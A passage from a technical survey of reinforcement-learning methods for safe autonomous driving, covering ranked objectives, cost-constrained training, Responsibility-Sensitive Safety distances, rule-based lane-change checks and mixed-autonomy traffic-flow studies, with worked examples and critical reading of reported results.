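| Brake | −0.01 | 0 | −0.01 |
| Hold speed | −0.02 | 0.6 | 0.58 |
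| Accelerate | −0.30 | 1.0 | 0.70 |

The sum favours accelerating. Doubling the weight on safety would make it favour holding speed, but it would favour accelerating again if the progress for accelerating were 2 instead of 1. A strict ranking compares safety first and uses progress only to break ties. It chooses braking, because a safety score of −0.01 is better than the −0.02 for holding speed, and a difference that small could keep the car stationary for ever. A ranking with a tolerance of 0.05 treats braking and holding speed as equally safe and rules out accelerating, however much progress it would make. It then chooses holding speed because that makes more progress than braking.

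In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2026) build a ranking of objectives into the learning algorithm, with safety first, followed by risk, lane keeping, progress and comfort. Their network estimates the full distribution of returns for each objective instead of the average. To compare actions, the algorithm takes the best value that any action reaches at each quantile and measures how far each action falls below it.

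Suppose braking returns −0.1, 0 and 0 for safety in bad, middling and good luck, and accelerating returns −0.9, 0 and 0. Braking matches the best return in each case, so it has no shortfall, while accelerating has an average shortfall of 0.27. With a tolerance of 0.2, accelerating is ruled out. With a tolerance of 0.4, the two count as equally safe and lower-priority objectives decide between them, so the policy can still take more risk to make progress, up to the tolerance. The real algorithm first rescales the returns for each objective, so a tolerance of 0.2 doesn't correspond to any particular crash probability.

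The algorithm applies the same filter during training. When it computes the target for progress, it considers only next actions that pass the comparisons on safety, risk and lane keeping. Otherwise the network's estimates of future progress would be based on actions that the car will never take.

The tests again used unfamiliar CARLA intersections without traffic lights. Abouelazm and colleagues trained each method three times and tested each trained network three times. The table compares the ranked version with an implicit quantile network (IQN), which also learns the range of returns but trains on a weighted sum.

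| Traffic density | Collisions | Left the road | Reached the goal | Route completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 24.8% / 17.5% | 1.3% / 1.0% | 73.7% / 81.6% | 76% / 81% |
| 0.75 | 47.2% / 31.4% | 1.4% / 0.5% | 51.3% / 67.9% | 61% / 72% |
| 1.0 | 53.8% / 35.3% | 2.6% / 0.7% | 43.4% / 63.7% | 56% / 69% |

Ranking reduced collisions without sending cars off the road or reducing progress. But in the densest traffic, the weighted-sum network's collision rate had a standard deviation of about 16 points across runs, almost as large as the gap between the methods. The ranked network's standard deviation was 4.5 points. Its lower variation is an advantage, though three training runs are few.

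The result also depends on the tolerance and the network's design. With a tolerance of 0.4, the ranked network collided in 51% of drives in the densest traffic, hardly better than the weighted sum. Estimating each objective separately and then averaging the estimates did worse, at 60%. Comparing a single number for the worst outcomes instead of whole distributions did worst, at 74%, perhaps because estimates of rare bad outcomes are noisy. Applying the ranking during training raised the share of drives that reached the goal but did not reduce collisions. A network that applied it only when choosing actions collided in 34% of drives, slightly less often than one that also applied it during training.

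Some of the advantage of ranking may come from a weak baseline. In the group's earlier paper, a plain DQN trained on a weighted sum with the risk penalty collided in 38.8% of drives at full density, on test intersections described the same way. That is far closer to the ranked network's 35.3% than to the weighted-sum baseline's 53.8%. The two experiments may differ in training length and other settings, so the figures aren't strictly comparable.

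### Limiting expected harm

Designers can also avoid choosing a crash penalty by using a constraint. They define a cost, such as 1 for each collision, and look for the policy with the highest return among those whose expected cost stays below a limit. An exercise in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* compares a policy with a return of 90 and a cost of 12 to one with a return of 70 and a cost of 5. Ordinary reinforcement learning favors the first because it maximizes return alone, but a cost limit of 8 allows only the second.

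The usual way to train such a policy is to turn the limit back into a penalty whose size adjusts itself. If $J_R$ is the expected return, $J_C$ the expected cost and $d$ the limit, the policy maximises

$$J_R - \lambda\,(J_C - d)$$

while a second rule updates the multiplier $\lambda$ after each round of training:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(J_C - d)\bigr)$$

Here $\eta$ is a step size. Suppose the limit is one collision per 100 drives, the car collides in five of 100, and $\eta$ is 10. The multiplier rises by 10 × (0.05 − 0.01) = 0.4 in that round and keeps rising while the car exceeds the limit. Once the car collides less often than the limit allows, the multiplier falls, so the car doesn't become more cautious than the designer asked.

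Another exercise in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* can illustrate how this affects a decision. Compared with the average action, an action raises the return by 3 and the cost by 0.8. At a multiplier of 2, its net advantage is 3 − 2 × 0.8 = 1.4, so training makes it more likely. At a multiplier of 4, its net advantage is −0.2, so training makes it less likely.

The method suits a designer who will accept a small risk. In the example from Massiani and colleagues, the allowed risk is 10% and the car changes its behaviour at a penalty of 10. The multiplier climbs past 10, the car switches to the safe action, and the multiplier slowly falls until the car switches back to the risky one. Because the multiplier rises nine times as fast as it falls, the car takes the risky action in about a tenth of the training rounds. The limit holds on average, but the car is always taking one action or the other,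 so the final network depends on when training stops. The car can also break the limit many times while the multiplier is still rising, which matters if training takes place on a real road.

A single multiplier also penalizes risk at the same rate everywhere, according to *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), even though the limit may be easy to keep on an empty road and hard to keep at a merge. A limit on average risk allows a car to be reckless on a few drives if it is very safe on most. *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026) describes an alternative called feasible actor-critic, which learns a different multiplier for each state. *CRLLK* (2025) constrains lane departures as well as collisions, with a separate multiplier for each, so that training finds weights that designers otherwise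 tune by hand.

### Predicting the next violation

Constrained training often makes a car too cautious, partly because early crashes discourage exploration. Keswani and Bhattacharyya (2025), in *Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations*, tested a remedy on recorded traffic from Waymo and from nuPlan, another large driving dataset. A second, smaller network learns to predict how many steps remain before the car next collides or leaves the road, looking up to 60 steps ahead. After each drive, the program labels each moment with the number of steps that actually remained. The driving policy receives the prediction as extra input, so it can distinguish a harmless situation from one that usually ends in a collision or off the road.

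The reward increases with distance travelled along the route, with 10 added for arriving. The cost is 2 each for a collision and for leaving the road. Keswani and Bhattacharyya trained five constrained algorithms with and without the predictor on 5,000 scenes from each dataset, and tested them on 1,000 other scenes in which the surrounding vehicles react to the car. The table lists the figures without the predictor first.

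| Algorithm | Waymo: cost | Waymo: arrived | nuPlan: cost | nuPlan: arrived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 2.00 / 1.52 | 88% / 82% | 3.26 / 1.33 | 79% / 78% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2.03 / 1.54 | 81% / 90% | 1.57 / 1.15 | 72% / 66% |
| TRPO-PID | 1.15 / 1.22 | 67% / 92% | 2.49 / 5.17 | 52% / 71% |
| OnCRPO | 2.61 / 1.60 | 82% / 83% | 1.56 / 3.52 | 92% / 74% |
| P3O | 1.96 / 1.25 | 89% / 93% | 3.24 / 2.75 | 78% / 85% |

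PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-PID adjust a multiplier, and the other algorithms enforce the limit in different ways. The predictor lowered the cost in seven of the ten comparisons and raised the arrival rate in six, but it did both in only four. Only P3O improved on both measures in both datasets. On nuPlan, the predictor more than doubled the costs of TRPO-PID and OnCRPO. Replaying the human drivers' recorded routes gave costs of 0.16 on Waymo and 0.07 on nuPlan, far below those of any trained car.

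The predictor helped most clearly when random errors were added to the distance measurements. The cost of plain CPO rose from about 2 to more than 10 even at low noise levels, while CPO with the predictor stayed below 3. However, the predictor takes 52 milliseconds to run, about half the time available to a car that makes ten decisions a second.

The experiment's cost combines collisions with leaving the road, so the results don't show how many crashes the predictor prevented. The baselines also lacked an ordinary PPO agent with a fixed collision penalty. The study therefore compares constrained learners only with one another, which leaves open whether a constraint works better than a well-chosen penalty. Its significance tests treat the 1,000 scenes as the sample, so they reveal little about how the results would change if the networks were trained again.

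### Learned desires and a planner with hard constraints

Ranking and constraints still rely on the network to learn what is dangerous. In 2016, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proposed removing that reliance, because rare accidents make returns too noisy to learn from. Their network chooses what they call desires, and a conventional, non-learned planner turns them into a path.

In the double merge, a set of desires consists of a target speed, one of seven sideways positions and a label for every nearby vehicle. Each label is an instruction to give way to that vehicle, go ahead of it or keep a distance from it. The planner represents a path over the next second as ten points, 0.1 seconds apart, and looks for the path that best fits the desires. If the label is "give way", the car should reach the point where the paths cross at least half a second after the other vehicle. If the other vehicle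 gets there in 0.4 seconds and the car in 0.6, the path receives a penalty of 0.3. A path that arrives at 0.9 seconds or later receives no penalty.

The planner can accept these penalties for a poor fit, but it can't break the hard constraints. It discards any path that leaves the road or comes close to another vehicle's predicted position at about the same time. A bad choice of desires can therefore make the car slow or awkward, but it can't make the planner choose a path on which it predicts a collision.

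With eight other vehicles there are 7 × 3⁸, or nearly 46,000, combinations of position and labels, before counting speeds. The network therefore decides in steps. It first chooses whether to change lane, then whether to go now, push in gradually or wait, then whether to speed up, and finally labels the vehicles one at a time. This also shortens the learning problem, because the program can evaluate the labels over the next two or three seconds instead of the full 25-second drive.

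The researchers first trained the network to imitate human drivers and then improved it through self-play. They published videos but no collision rates, and they call the work a demonstration because it relies on proprietary software. The design has been influential as an idea, but the paper contains no experimental evidence that it is safer.

The one-second horizon is a weak point. At 16 metres per second, roughly the speed in the double merge, a car braking at 8 metres per second squared needs two seconds to stop. A path can be collision-free for the next second and still lead to a point where no action can prevent a collision, so the planner needs a rule that accounts for stopping distance.

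### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, supplied one. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS, defines the smallest safe gap between a car and the vehicle ahead by assuming that things go wrong in a particular way. The leader brakes as hard as anyone could reasonably expect. The car behind accelerates throughout its response time, and then brakes at a rate it can be relied on to achieve. The gap must be long enough for both to stop without touching:

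$$d_{\min} = v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r+a\rho)^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}$$

Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front vehicles, $\rho$ is the response time, and $a$ is the rear vehicle's highest acceleration during that time. The rear vehicle brakes at $b_{\min}$ or harder, and the front vehicle brakes at no more than $b_{\max}$. If the formula gives a negative number, the safe gap is zero.

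The paper leaves the values to regulators, so these are illustrative. Suppose both vehicles travel at 30 metres per second. The rear car accelerates at 2 metres per second squared during a response time of 0.5 seconds, then brakes at 4 metres per second squared, while the leader brakes at 8. During the response time, the rear car covers 15.25 metres and reaches 31 metres per second. It then needs 120.1 metres to stop, and the leader needs 56.25. The safe gap is 15.25 + 120.1 − 56.25, or about 79 metres.

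That is a time headway of 2.6 seconds, longer than the 1.8-second rule of thumb. With five-metre cars, a lane at this spacing carries about 1,280 vehicles an hour, against 1,830 at 1.8 seconds. If the rear car is assumed to brake at 6 m/s² instead of 4, the gap shrinks to 39 metres and the lane carries about 2,450. Whether the rule lowers or raises traffic flow compared with the 1.8-second headway therefore depends on the assumed braking rates.

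RSS also requires that when a gap becomes too short, for example because another car cuts in, the car brake at $b_{\min}$ or harder after its response time, until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. Similar rules cover sideways gaps, oncoming traffic, right of way and places where a parked car might hide a child. If both drivers respond as the rules require, they cannot collide.

RSS guarantees only that the car will not cause an accident. A car in the middle lane of a busy highway can't stop the vehicles around it from hitting it, so a rule that demanded absolute safety would keep it from driving there at all. If a leader brakes harder than $b_{\max}$, the rules hold the leader responsible. That may be fair, but the passengers in the car behind can still be hurt.

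### A rule-checked lane-change network

RSS checks can block any action that would break a safe distance. *Lane Change Decision-making through Deep Reinforcement Learning with Rule-based Constraints* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) tests a simpler check on a simulated three-lane highway with up to 12 other cars. A DQN chooses whether to change lanes, and a fixed controller sets the speed. Before each lane change, a program predicts the paths of the car and the vehicles in the target lane, assuming those vehicles hold their speed and stay in lane. If any predicted distance falls below a threshold, the car stays in its lane.

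The reward increases with speed and subtracts 10 points for a lane change that ends in a collision, 5 for trying to leave the three lanes, 3 for changing lanes with nobody ahead and 0.3 for any other lane change. Over ten laps of nearly 7 kilometres each, the checked DQN had eight laps without a collision and the plain DQN had two. The checked DQN changed lanes 9 times a lap instead of 37 and was slightly faster, at 47.0 miles per hour against 46.2, probably because the plain DQN wasted time on pointless lane changes.

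A gap as large as eight clean laps versus two would occur by chance only about 2% of the time. But a hand-written lane-changing rule had six clean laps out of ten, and the difference between eight and six means very little. According to the paper, all four drivers tested used the same low-level correction, so it is also unclear what the plain DQN was missing.

Ghimire, Roy Choudhury and Lagudu (2021) repeated the experiment with the published code in a student project, *Lane Change Decision-Making through Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They report the same eight and two clean laps in ten. Their table also gives the same average of 8.80 lane changes for the checked network, but their text gives about ten, so the project only weakly supports the original result.

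### What the checks cost

Strict safety checks prevent collisions by assuming the worst, which can make a car slow or jerky. Kamran, Engelgeh and colleagues measured this effect in *Minimizing Safety Interference for Safe and Comfortable Automated Driving*, using simulated junctions where obstacles hide some of the traffic. Their check assumes that a car is speeding towards the junction just out of sight, that every visible car is closer and faster than it appears, and that the vehicle ahead may brake to a halt. It allows an action only if the automated car could afterwards stop half a metre short of the crossing point or clear it with half a second to spare. Otherwise, an emergency manoeuvre takes over.

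The reward has no collision term. The car earns 1 for getting across and loses 1 if the check has to step in. None of the drivers collided in 30 test scenarios, so they can be compared on time and smoothness alone. The table gives the average crossing time in seconds, then the sum of squared emergency jerk per drive, which measures how harshly the check intervened.

| Driver | Exact measurements | Noisy measurements |
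|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rule, fastest safe action | 7.7 s / 84 | 7.8 s / 92 |
| DQN | 20.0 s / 11 | 21.4 s / 14 |
| Distributional network, fast setting | 9.8 s / 25 | 8.8 s / 43 |
| Distributional network, comfortable setting | 11.7 s / 10 | 11.1 s / 26 |

In both columns, 30% of the other drivers give way. The hand-written rule crosses quickly but relies on the check to intervene, so passengers feel sudden emergency manoeuvres. The DQN avoids triggering the check by waiting more than twice as long. The distributional network learns the range of possible returns, and a setting chosen at run time determines how much weight it gives to the worst of them. It crosses one to four seconds later than the rule, with much gentler interventions. Kamran and colleagues chose its fastest and most comfortable settings after seeing the results, which makes it look slightly better, but the gap to the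 DQN is large.

Designers can also make the check less restrictive by allowing a more violent emergency manoeuvre, which lets the check wait longer before it steps in. The car then crosses sooner, but the average ride is rougher. A different kind of check makes the smallest possible correction to the action instead of replacing it. *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* describes a safety layer that learns how each command affects the expected cost. If the current cost is 0.1, each unit of acceleration adds 0.3 and the limit is 0.4, the layer cuts a command of 2 metres per second squared to 1. This is gentler than an emergency stop, but its protection depends on the accuracy of the learned cost estimate.

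A safety check can also distort what the network learns. If the network proposes accelerating but the check makes the car brake, and the drive goes well, storing "accelerate" with the good result teaches the network that accelerating was safe. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the critic learns from the action the car carried out. Kamran and colleagues instead end the training drive as soon as the check intervenes.

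### When the assumptions fail

A fixed rule protects the car only while its assumptions hold. If the leader in the 79-metre example brakes at 10 metres per second squared instead of the assumed 8, it stops in 45 metres instead of 56, and the gap is 11 metres too short. If a wet road limits the car behind to braking at 3 instead of 4, that car needs 40 metres more than the rule allowed. RSS lets designers choose different values for wet or icy roads, but the car has to know the road's condition.

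Simple predictions fail more often. Wang and colleagues' check assumes that other cars hold their speed and lane, but drivers regularly change both. A test driver that changed lanes at random, subject to the check, collided in four of its ten laps, so the check failed to prevent many dangerous situations. The trained network had fewer collisions partly because it attempted far fewer lane changes.

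Sensors are another weak point. The check in Kamran and colleagues' experiment allows for measurement errors of up to three standard deviations, and its record is clean because the simulator never produces a larger one. If the errors followed a normal distribution, about one measurement in 740 would exceed that limit in the dangerous direction. With a measurement every 0.3 seconds, this would happen roughly every four minutes for each quantity measured. Most such errors would do no harm, since the other assumptions leave some margin. Missing a pedestrian altogether is worse, because the check then has nothing to apply its rules to. For this reason, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues limit their guarantee to planning and treat sensing errors as a separate problem.

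A method that blocks only the car's own collisions can also miss the harm the car causes to other vehicles. Ghimire and colleagues noticed that a minor collision by their car sometimes set off a series of crashes among the vehicles behind it. The reward function deducted the same 10 points as for any other collision, and the safety rate counted the whole series as one bad lap.

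## Simulations of traffic flow with a few learned vehicles

A car affects the vehicles behind it even without a crash, because they have to adjust to its gap and braking. Most of the rewards described so far score only the ego vehicle's speed and safety. Other studies train a small share of the cars in simulated traffic to make the whole road flow better, and they show how much safety and flow conflict.

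### Headway and lane capacity

In steady traffic, a vehicle passes a given point every $T + L/v$ seconds. Here $T$ is the time headway, and $L/v$ is the time a vehicle of length $L$ needs to cover its own length at speed $v$. The flow of a lane is therefore

$$q = \frac{1}{T + L/v}$$

At 30 metres per second, a five-metre car covers its own length in 0.17 seconds. A lane therefore carries about 3,090 vehicles an hour with a headway of 1 second and about 1,660 with a headway of 2 seconds, so doubling the headway cuts capacity by nearly half. Speed affects capacity most in a queue. With a headway of 1 second, the lane carries 1,800 vehicles an hour at 5 metres per second and only 600 at 1 metre per second.

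A few cars with longer or shorter headways change the flow only slightly. If everyone keeps a headway of 1 second and one car in ten switches to 2 seconds, the flow falls by 8%. If everyone keeps 2 seconds and one in ten switches to 1 second, it rises by 5%. Any larger gain from a small share of learned cars has to come from something other than their shorter headways.

### Stop-and-go waves

The congestion that a few learned vehicles could reduce most likely comes from stop-and-go waves. When a car slows down, the driver behind reacts late and has to brake a little harder, as does the next driver. In an experiment by Sugiyama and colleagues, 22 people drove around a single-lane ring 230 metres long. Waves formed without any merge, lane change or traffic light, then travelled backwards through the traffic and brought part of it to a standstill.

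Suppose each driver's speed dips by 5% more than that of the car ahead. A dip of 2 metres per second grows to 5.3 after 20 cars and to about 23 after 50, which is nearly a full stop from highway speed. Now suppose one car in ten is a learned car that keeps a larger gap, brakes early and passes on only 60% of the dip. The nine human drivers between two learned cars multiply the dip by 1.55 and the learned car multiplies it by 0.6, so the dip shrinks by 7% with each group of ten. If only one car in 40 is learned, that car must pass on less than 15% of the dip for it to shrink.

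Waves reduce flow because a slow lane carries few vehicles and because drivers leave a jam one at a time. They also make drivers brake as they approach slow or stationary cars, when time to collision falls. A learned car that damps waves could therefore improve both flow and safety, even if it keeps a longer gap than average.

### One learned car on a ring

Wu, Kreidieh and colleagues (2017), in *Flow*, simulated the ring experiment with 21 cars that follow the Intelligent Driver Model and one that learns. Flow is an open-source library that connects traffic simulators such as SUMO to reinforcement-learning software. The reward is the average speed of all the cars minus a penalty for acceleration, with no term for collisions. The learned car observes only its own speed, its gap to the car ahead and the difference in their speeds. For the first 75 seconds of each run it drives like the others,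 so that a wave can form.

The driver model determines the best speed that one car could bring about. On a ring of 260 metres, 22 five-metre cars have an average gap of 6.82 metres. At low speed, the model's target gap is 2 metres plus the distance a car covers in 1 second, so all the cars can drive steadily at 4.82 metres per second. The learned car brought the traffic close to that limit, while *FollowerStopper*, a hand-written controller from an earlier field experiment, stabilised it at 4.15 metres per second. The learned car also came close to the limit on rings from 210 to 290 metres long, although it had trained only on rings of 220 to 270 metres.

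The smaller of the two learned networks, which has no memory, left the largest gap in front of the car. On a single lane, a wide gap that absorbs waves is good for both safety and speed. On a road with several lanes, other drivers could move into the gap, and Wu and colleagues suggest accounting for this in the reward.

On a 230-metre ring, steady human-style traffic moves at 3.45 metres per second, and smoothing alone can't raise the speed above that. With three learned cars in a row the average was 3.70, and with eleven it was 4.44, so some cars must have followed more closely than the driver model does. At 4.44 metres per second, the driver model sets a gap of 6.4 metres for each of the eleven human-style cars, which leaves about 4.5 metres for each learned car. Wu and colleagues confirm that the learned cars formed a platoon with shorter gaps. The extra speed comes from these shorter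 gaps, and the reward does not penalise the added danger.

In a two-lane version with 44 cars, six learned cars spread out three to a lane and prevented waves in both lanes. The average speed was 3.66 metres per second, about 6% above steady flow. The paper's summary gives a much larger gain of at least 40% in every setting with 5–10% learned cars. For the rings, that gain must be relative to traffic with waves.

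The same library includes a figure-eight road on which 14 cars cross their own path at an intersection without traffic lights. One learned car raised the average speed by 57%, and 14 learned cars raised it by 150%. SUMO's right-of-way rules prevent collisions, so a car that times its crossing badly loses time instead of crashing. The speeds don't show how close the cars would come to colliding without those rules.

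### A merge and a bottleneck

Ring roads have no entrances or exits, unlike the straight highway that Kreidieh, Wu and Bayen simulated in *Dissipating stop-and-go waves in closed and open networks via deep reinforcement learning*. Cars joining the highway from a ramp set off stop-and-go waves that travelled upstream. When 10% of the cars used a learned driving policy, the waves almost disappeared, throughput rose by 13% and the average speed nearly doubled. Even 2.5% made the waves much smaller and less frequent.

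Speed rose far more than flow. Flow equals speed times the number of cars per kilometre, so if speed doubles and flow rises by 13%, the road holds a little over half as many cars at any moment. Drivers therefore gain mostly in travel time, and the 13% is the better measure of added capacity.

The largest flow gains came at a lane drop. In *Optimizing Mixed Autonomy Traffic Flow With Decentralized Autonomous Vehicles and Multi-Agent RL*, Vinitsky, Lichtle and colleagues (2020) built a scaled-down model of the San Francisco–Oakland Bay Bridge, where four lanes merge into two and then one. Traffic flows freely when up to about 2,300 vehicles arrive per hour. Above 2,500, a jam almost always forms, and the outflow drops to about 1,550 vehicles per hour and stays low until fewer cars arrive.

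The learned cars control only their acceleration on the approach. They wait at the entrance and hold back the cars behind them, much as a traffic light would. Every learned car uses the same network and receives the same reward, the number of vehicles that left the road in the last time step. The results below are for cars that sensed their neighbours and also received data on the bottleneck, with 3,500 vehicles an hour arriving.

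| Share of learned cars | Outflow, vehicles an hour | Gain over 1,550 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,817 | 17% |
| 10% | 1,888 | 22% |
| 20% | 1,980 | 28% |
| 40% | 2,034 | 31% |

When 40% of the cars were learned, they matched a real traffic light at the entrance and did much better than a hand-designed controller that used the cars in the same way. In a test with 10% learned cars, having the cars rely on their own sensors alone reduced flow by only about 100 vehicles an hour.

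The right waiting time depends on the share of learned cars. Vinitsky and colleagues illustrate this with a bottleneck that jams when more than 11 vehicles enter. At a share of 10%, each learned car leads about nine human drivers, so two groups would bring in 20 cars and one has to wait. At 20%, each leads about four, so two groups can go together. A network trained at 10% therefore did much worse at 40%. A single network trained on random shares between 5% and 40% kept the outflow at about 1,850 whatever the share.

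### Rewards for one's own speed and for everyone's

A car rewarded only for its own speed would not wait at a bottleneck, because the benefit goes to the cars behind it. Suppose a car on a ring road slows by 1 metre per second, which lets each of the other 21 cars go 0.1 metres per second faster. A reward for its own speed falls by 1, but a reward for the average speed of all 22 cars rises by 0.05, because the others gain 2.1 in total.

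The collective reward is harder to learn from because one car's choice changes the average only slightly, and the effect may arrive many seconds later. Kreidieh (2022), in *Efficient Learning Methods for Mixed Autonomy Traffic*, notes that a learned car's actions sometimes take hundreds of steps to affect the reward. The discount factor therefore matters more. Wu and colleagues used 0.999 with steps of 0.1 seconds, so an effect 20 seconds later keeps 82% of its value, compared with 13% at the more usual 0.99.

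Sharing a reward also doesn't guarantee that the cars' incentives will align. In the bottleneck, a car stops collecting rewards once it leaves the road. Vinitsky and colleagues illustrate this with two cars that can each go or wait. If both go, they jam the exit and each earns 1. If only one goes, traffic flows, but that car has left the road, so only the waiting car collects the reward of 2. The table gives one car's reward.

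| | Other car goes | Other car waits |
|---|---|---|
| This car goes | 1 | 0 |
| This car waits | 2 | 0 |

A car never gets less reward by waiting than by going, so both cars may wait forever, even though the reward was meant to encourage outflow. To address this, the researchers sent each departing car back to the entrance during training so that it kept collecting reward. Cars might learn to exploit this, so the researchers switched off the return trips for testing.

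### Setting how much a car gives up for others

Some studies let the designer set how selfishly or cooperatively a car drives. In *Cooperative Lane Changing via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2019) trained a DQN whose reward adds three terms: how close the car is to its desired speed, the road's traffic flow, and a penalty $\alpha$ for each lane change. They call $\alpha$ the cooperation coefficient because frequent lane changes disturb other drivers.

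The network was tested on a simulated three-lane highway where an accident blocks traffic for more than an hour. With $\alpha = 0$, stop-and-go waves formed behind the accident. With $\alpha = 8$, the waves disappeared and the traffic recovered sooner. Further tests without an accident compared twelve values of $\alpha$ from 0 to 48 on roads with two to six lanes. The value that gave the highest average speed was larger when more cars arrived and when the road had fewer lanes. No simple rule gave the best value for every condition.

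These results are weaker evidence about selfishness than the coefficient's name suggests. The reward included the traffic flow at every value of $\alpha$, so even the "non-cooperative" car was rewarded for everyone's progress. The discount factor was only 0.9, and a simulation step lasts about a tenth of a second. If the car decides at every step, a reward that arrives after a four-second lane change is discounted to about 1.5% of its value, while the penalty is not discounted. In that case, a penalty of 8 probably prevents nearly all lane changes, and the accident test would compare free lane changing with almost none.

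The study also can't show how $\alpha$ affects collisions, because a separate check slows a car whenever it comes within 8 metres plus half a second's travel of the car ahead, which is 18 metres at 20 metres per second. The check applies at every value of $\alpha$, so lane-change penalties that would otherwise lead to different numbers of crashes look equally safe.

Killing, Villaflor and Dolan (2021), in *Learning to Robustly Negotiate Bi-Directional Lane Usage in High-Conflict Driving Scenarios*, used a more direct measure of cooperation. Two cars meet head-on in a street narrowed by parked vehicles, and one has to pull into a gap. Apart from a collision penalty and other details, each car's reward is proportional to

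$$(1-c)\,v_{\text{own}} + c\,v_{\text{other}}$$

where the weight $c$ lies between 0 and 0.5. Suppose one car drives at 8 metres per second while the other waits. At $c = 0$, the car that goes first earns 8 and the one that waits earns nothing. At 0.25 they earn 6 and 2, so each still prefers to go first, but letting the other pass is now better than both standing still. At 0.5 each earns 4, and neither has a reason to insist.

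Each car has access to its own weight but not the other's, so it must infer from the other car's movements whether it will give way. The cars got past each other in over 99% of encounters, and Killing and colleagues report that changing $c$ changed how cooperatively a car drove. This is good evidence that a single number can set a driving style, but the result is for two cars on a quiet street and does not show how the same weight would affect traffic flow on a busy road.

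With more vehicles, several cars may have to cooperate to let another merge. In *Robustness and Adaptability of Reinforcement Learning based Cooperative Autonomous Driving* (2022), one learned car slows down to hold back aggressive human drivers, and others speed up to make room for a merging vehicle. The researchers chose scenes in which no learned car could make the merge safe alone. This favours cooperation, and merges that one driver could manage would probably gain less from it.

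### Self-interested cars that share a collision penalty

In *Markov Potential Game and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Yan and Liu (2026) train each car to maximise its own reward, without rewarding it for other cars' progress. They look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no car can gain by changing only its own policy.

Such an equilibrium can be hard to find. It becomes easier if the game has a potential, a single function that changes by exactly as much as a car's own return whenever that car alone changes its policy. All the cars can then climb the same function. Yan and Liu argue that a driving game has a potential if each reward contains only two kinds of term. Some depend on one car alone, such as its speed and comfort, and others apply equally to a pair of cars, such as a penalty for getting too close. With $A_i$ for car $i$'s own terms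 and $D_{ij}$ for the terms that cars $i$ and $j$ share, the potential is

$$\Phi = \sum_i A_i + \sum_{i<j} D_{ij}$$

The total return of all the cars is slightly different, because both cars in a pair bear the shared penalty:

$$\sum_i R_i = \sum_i A_i + 2\sum_{i<j} D_{ij}$$

Suppose a car can squeeze into a gap, gaining 3 on the reward terms that affect only itself but adding a danger penalty of 2 to both itself and the car behind. Its own return rises by 1, so a car maximising its own return takes the gap. The total return falls by 1, so a car maximising the total would wait. Even when the penalty is symmetrical, a car maximising its own return therefore gives shared danger only half the weight it has in the total. A designer who wants cars to maximise the total can double the shared terms.

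A car has to merge from a ramp into a lane between four leaders and four followers. All nine cars use the same network during training, a form of self-play. The reward penalises squared deviation from a speed of 15 metres per second, squared acceleration, low time to collision and arriving at the merge point at nearly the same time as another car. For comparison, Yan and Liu trained a single car with the same reward among drivers that follow the Intelligent Driver Model. The table gives results for the car trained with learning neighbours first, then for the car trained among Intelligent Driver Model drivers. The tests consist of 500 simulated merges with each kind of neighbour and 100 merges from recorded highway traffic, and results are averaged over five training runs.

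| Surrounding cars | Collisions | Merging car's mean speed, m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of the jointly trained network | 0% / 0% | 11.0 / 12.0 |
| Intelligent Driver Model | 0% / 0% | 5.7 / 9.7 |
| Constant speed, no reaction | 3.1% / 3.1% | 1.8 / 2.1 |
| Recorded human traffic | 0% / 3.6% | 7.1 / 6.8 |

Joint training made the ride smoother in every test, with much less acceleration and jerk. It also made the car slower in all three simulated settings, and 41% slower among formula-driven cars, where neither version collided. Human drivers in the recordings merged without a collision at 7.9 metres per second, faster than both learned cars. Yan and Liu used only one set of reward weights, so their results do not show how flow or collisions would change if each car's reward gave more weight to the other cars.

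The experiment also measures the merging car's speed but not how many vehicles the road carries. A car that merged quickly by making the cars behind it brake would score well on speed and collisions, even though it set off a wave behind it. *Optimizing Efficiency of Mixed Traffic through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead aims at efficiency and supplies a benchmark of 444 scenarios from 20 countries. To weigh safety against flow, a merge test would need to count both collisions and vehicles per hour, including the vehicles behind the merging car.

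### What if human drivers don't yield?

The simulated drivers in these studies follow formulas, and the results depend on how those formulas make them yield. In Yan and Liu's table, neither learned car collided when its neighbours braked for it, but both collided in about 3% of merges when the neighbours held a constant speed. The car trained alone among formula-driven neighbours also collided in 3.6% of merges into recorded traffic. The recorded drivers were reacting to a different car's merge, so a few of these collisions might not happen on a real road. But a driver who is distracted or refuses to yield behaves much like a car at constant speed.

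The same difficulty affects the theory of potentials. The proof assumes that a change in one car's policy doesn't affect how the other cars move. One car's accelerator doesn't physically move another car, but drivers watch a merging car and respond to it, and Yan and Liu's own network takes the distance and speed of neighbouring cars as input. The guarantee that training reaches an equilibrium therefore seems weaker for traffic in which drivers react to each other.

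Lane changes can also undo a gain. Vinitsky and colleagues trained their bottleneck cars in traffic where nobody could change lane. When they let human drivers change lanes, without retraining the network, the outflow fell sharply at low shares of learned cars, because drivers moved into the space in front of a waiting car. At higher shares the loss was small, because another learned car soon arrived to take the waiting car's place. SUMO's cars change lane instantly, which may exaggerate the problem, and the paper points out that painted lines could cheaply ban lane changes at the bottleneck. Still, the gains most relevant to roads today, those with a 5% share, are the most fragile.

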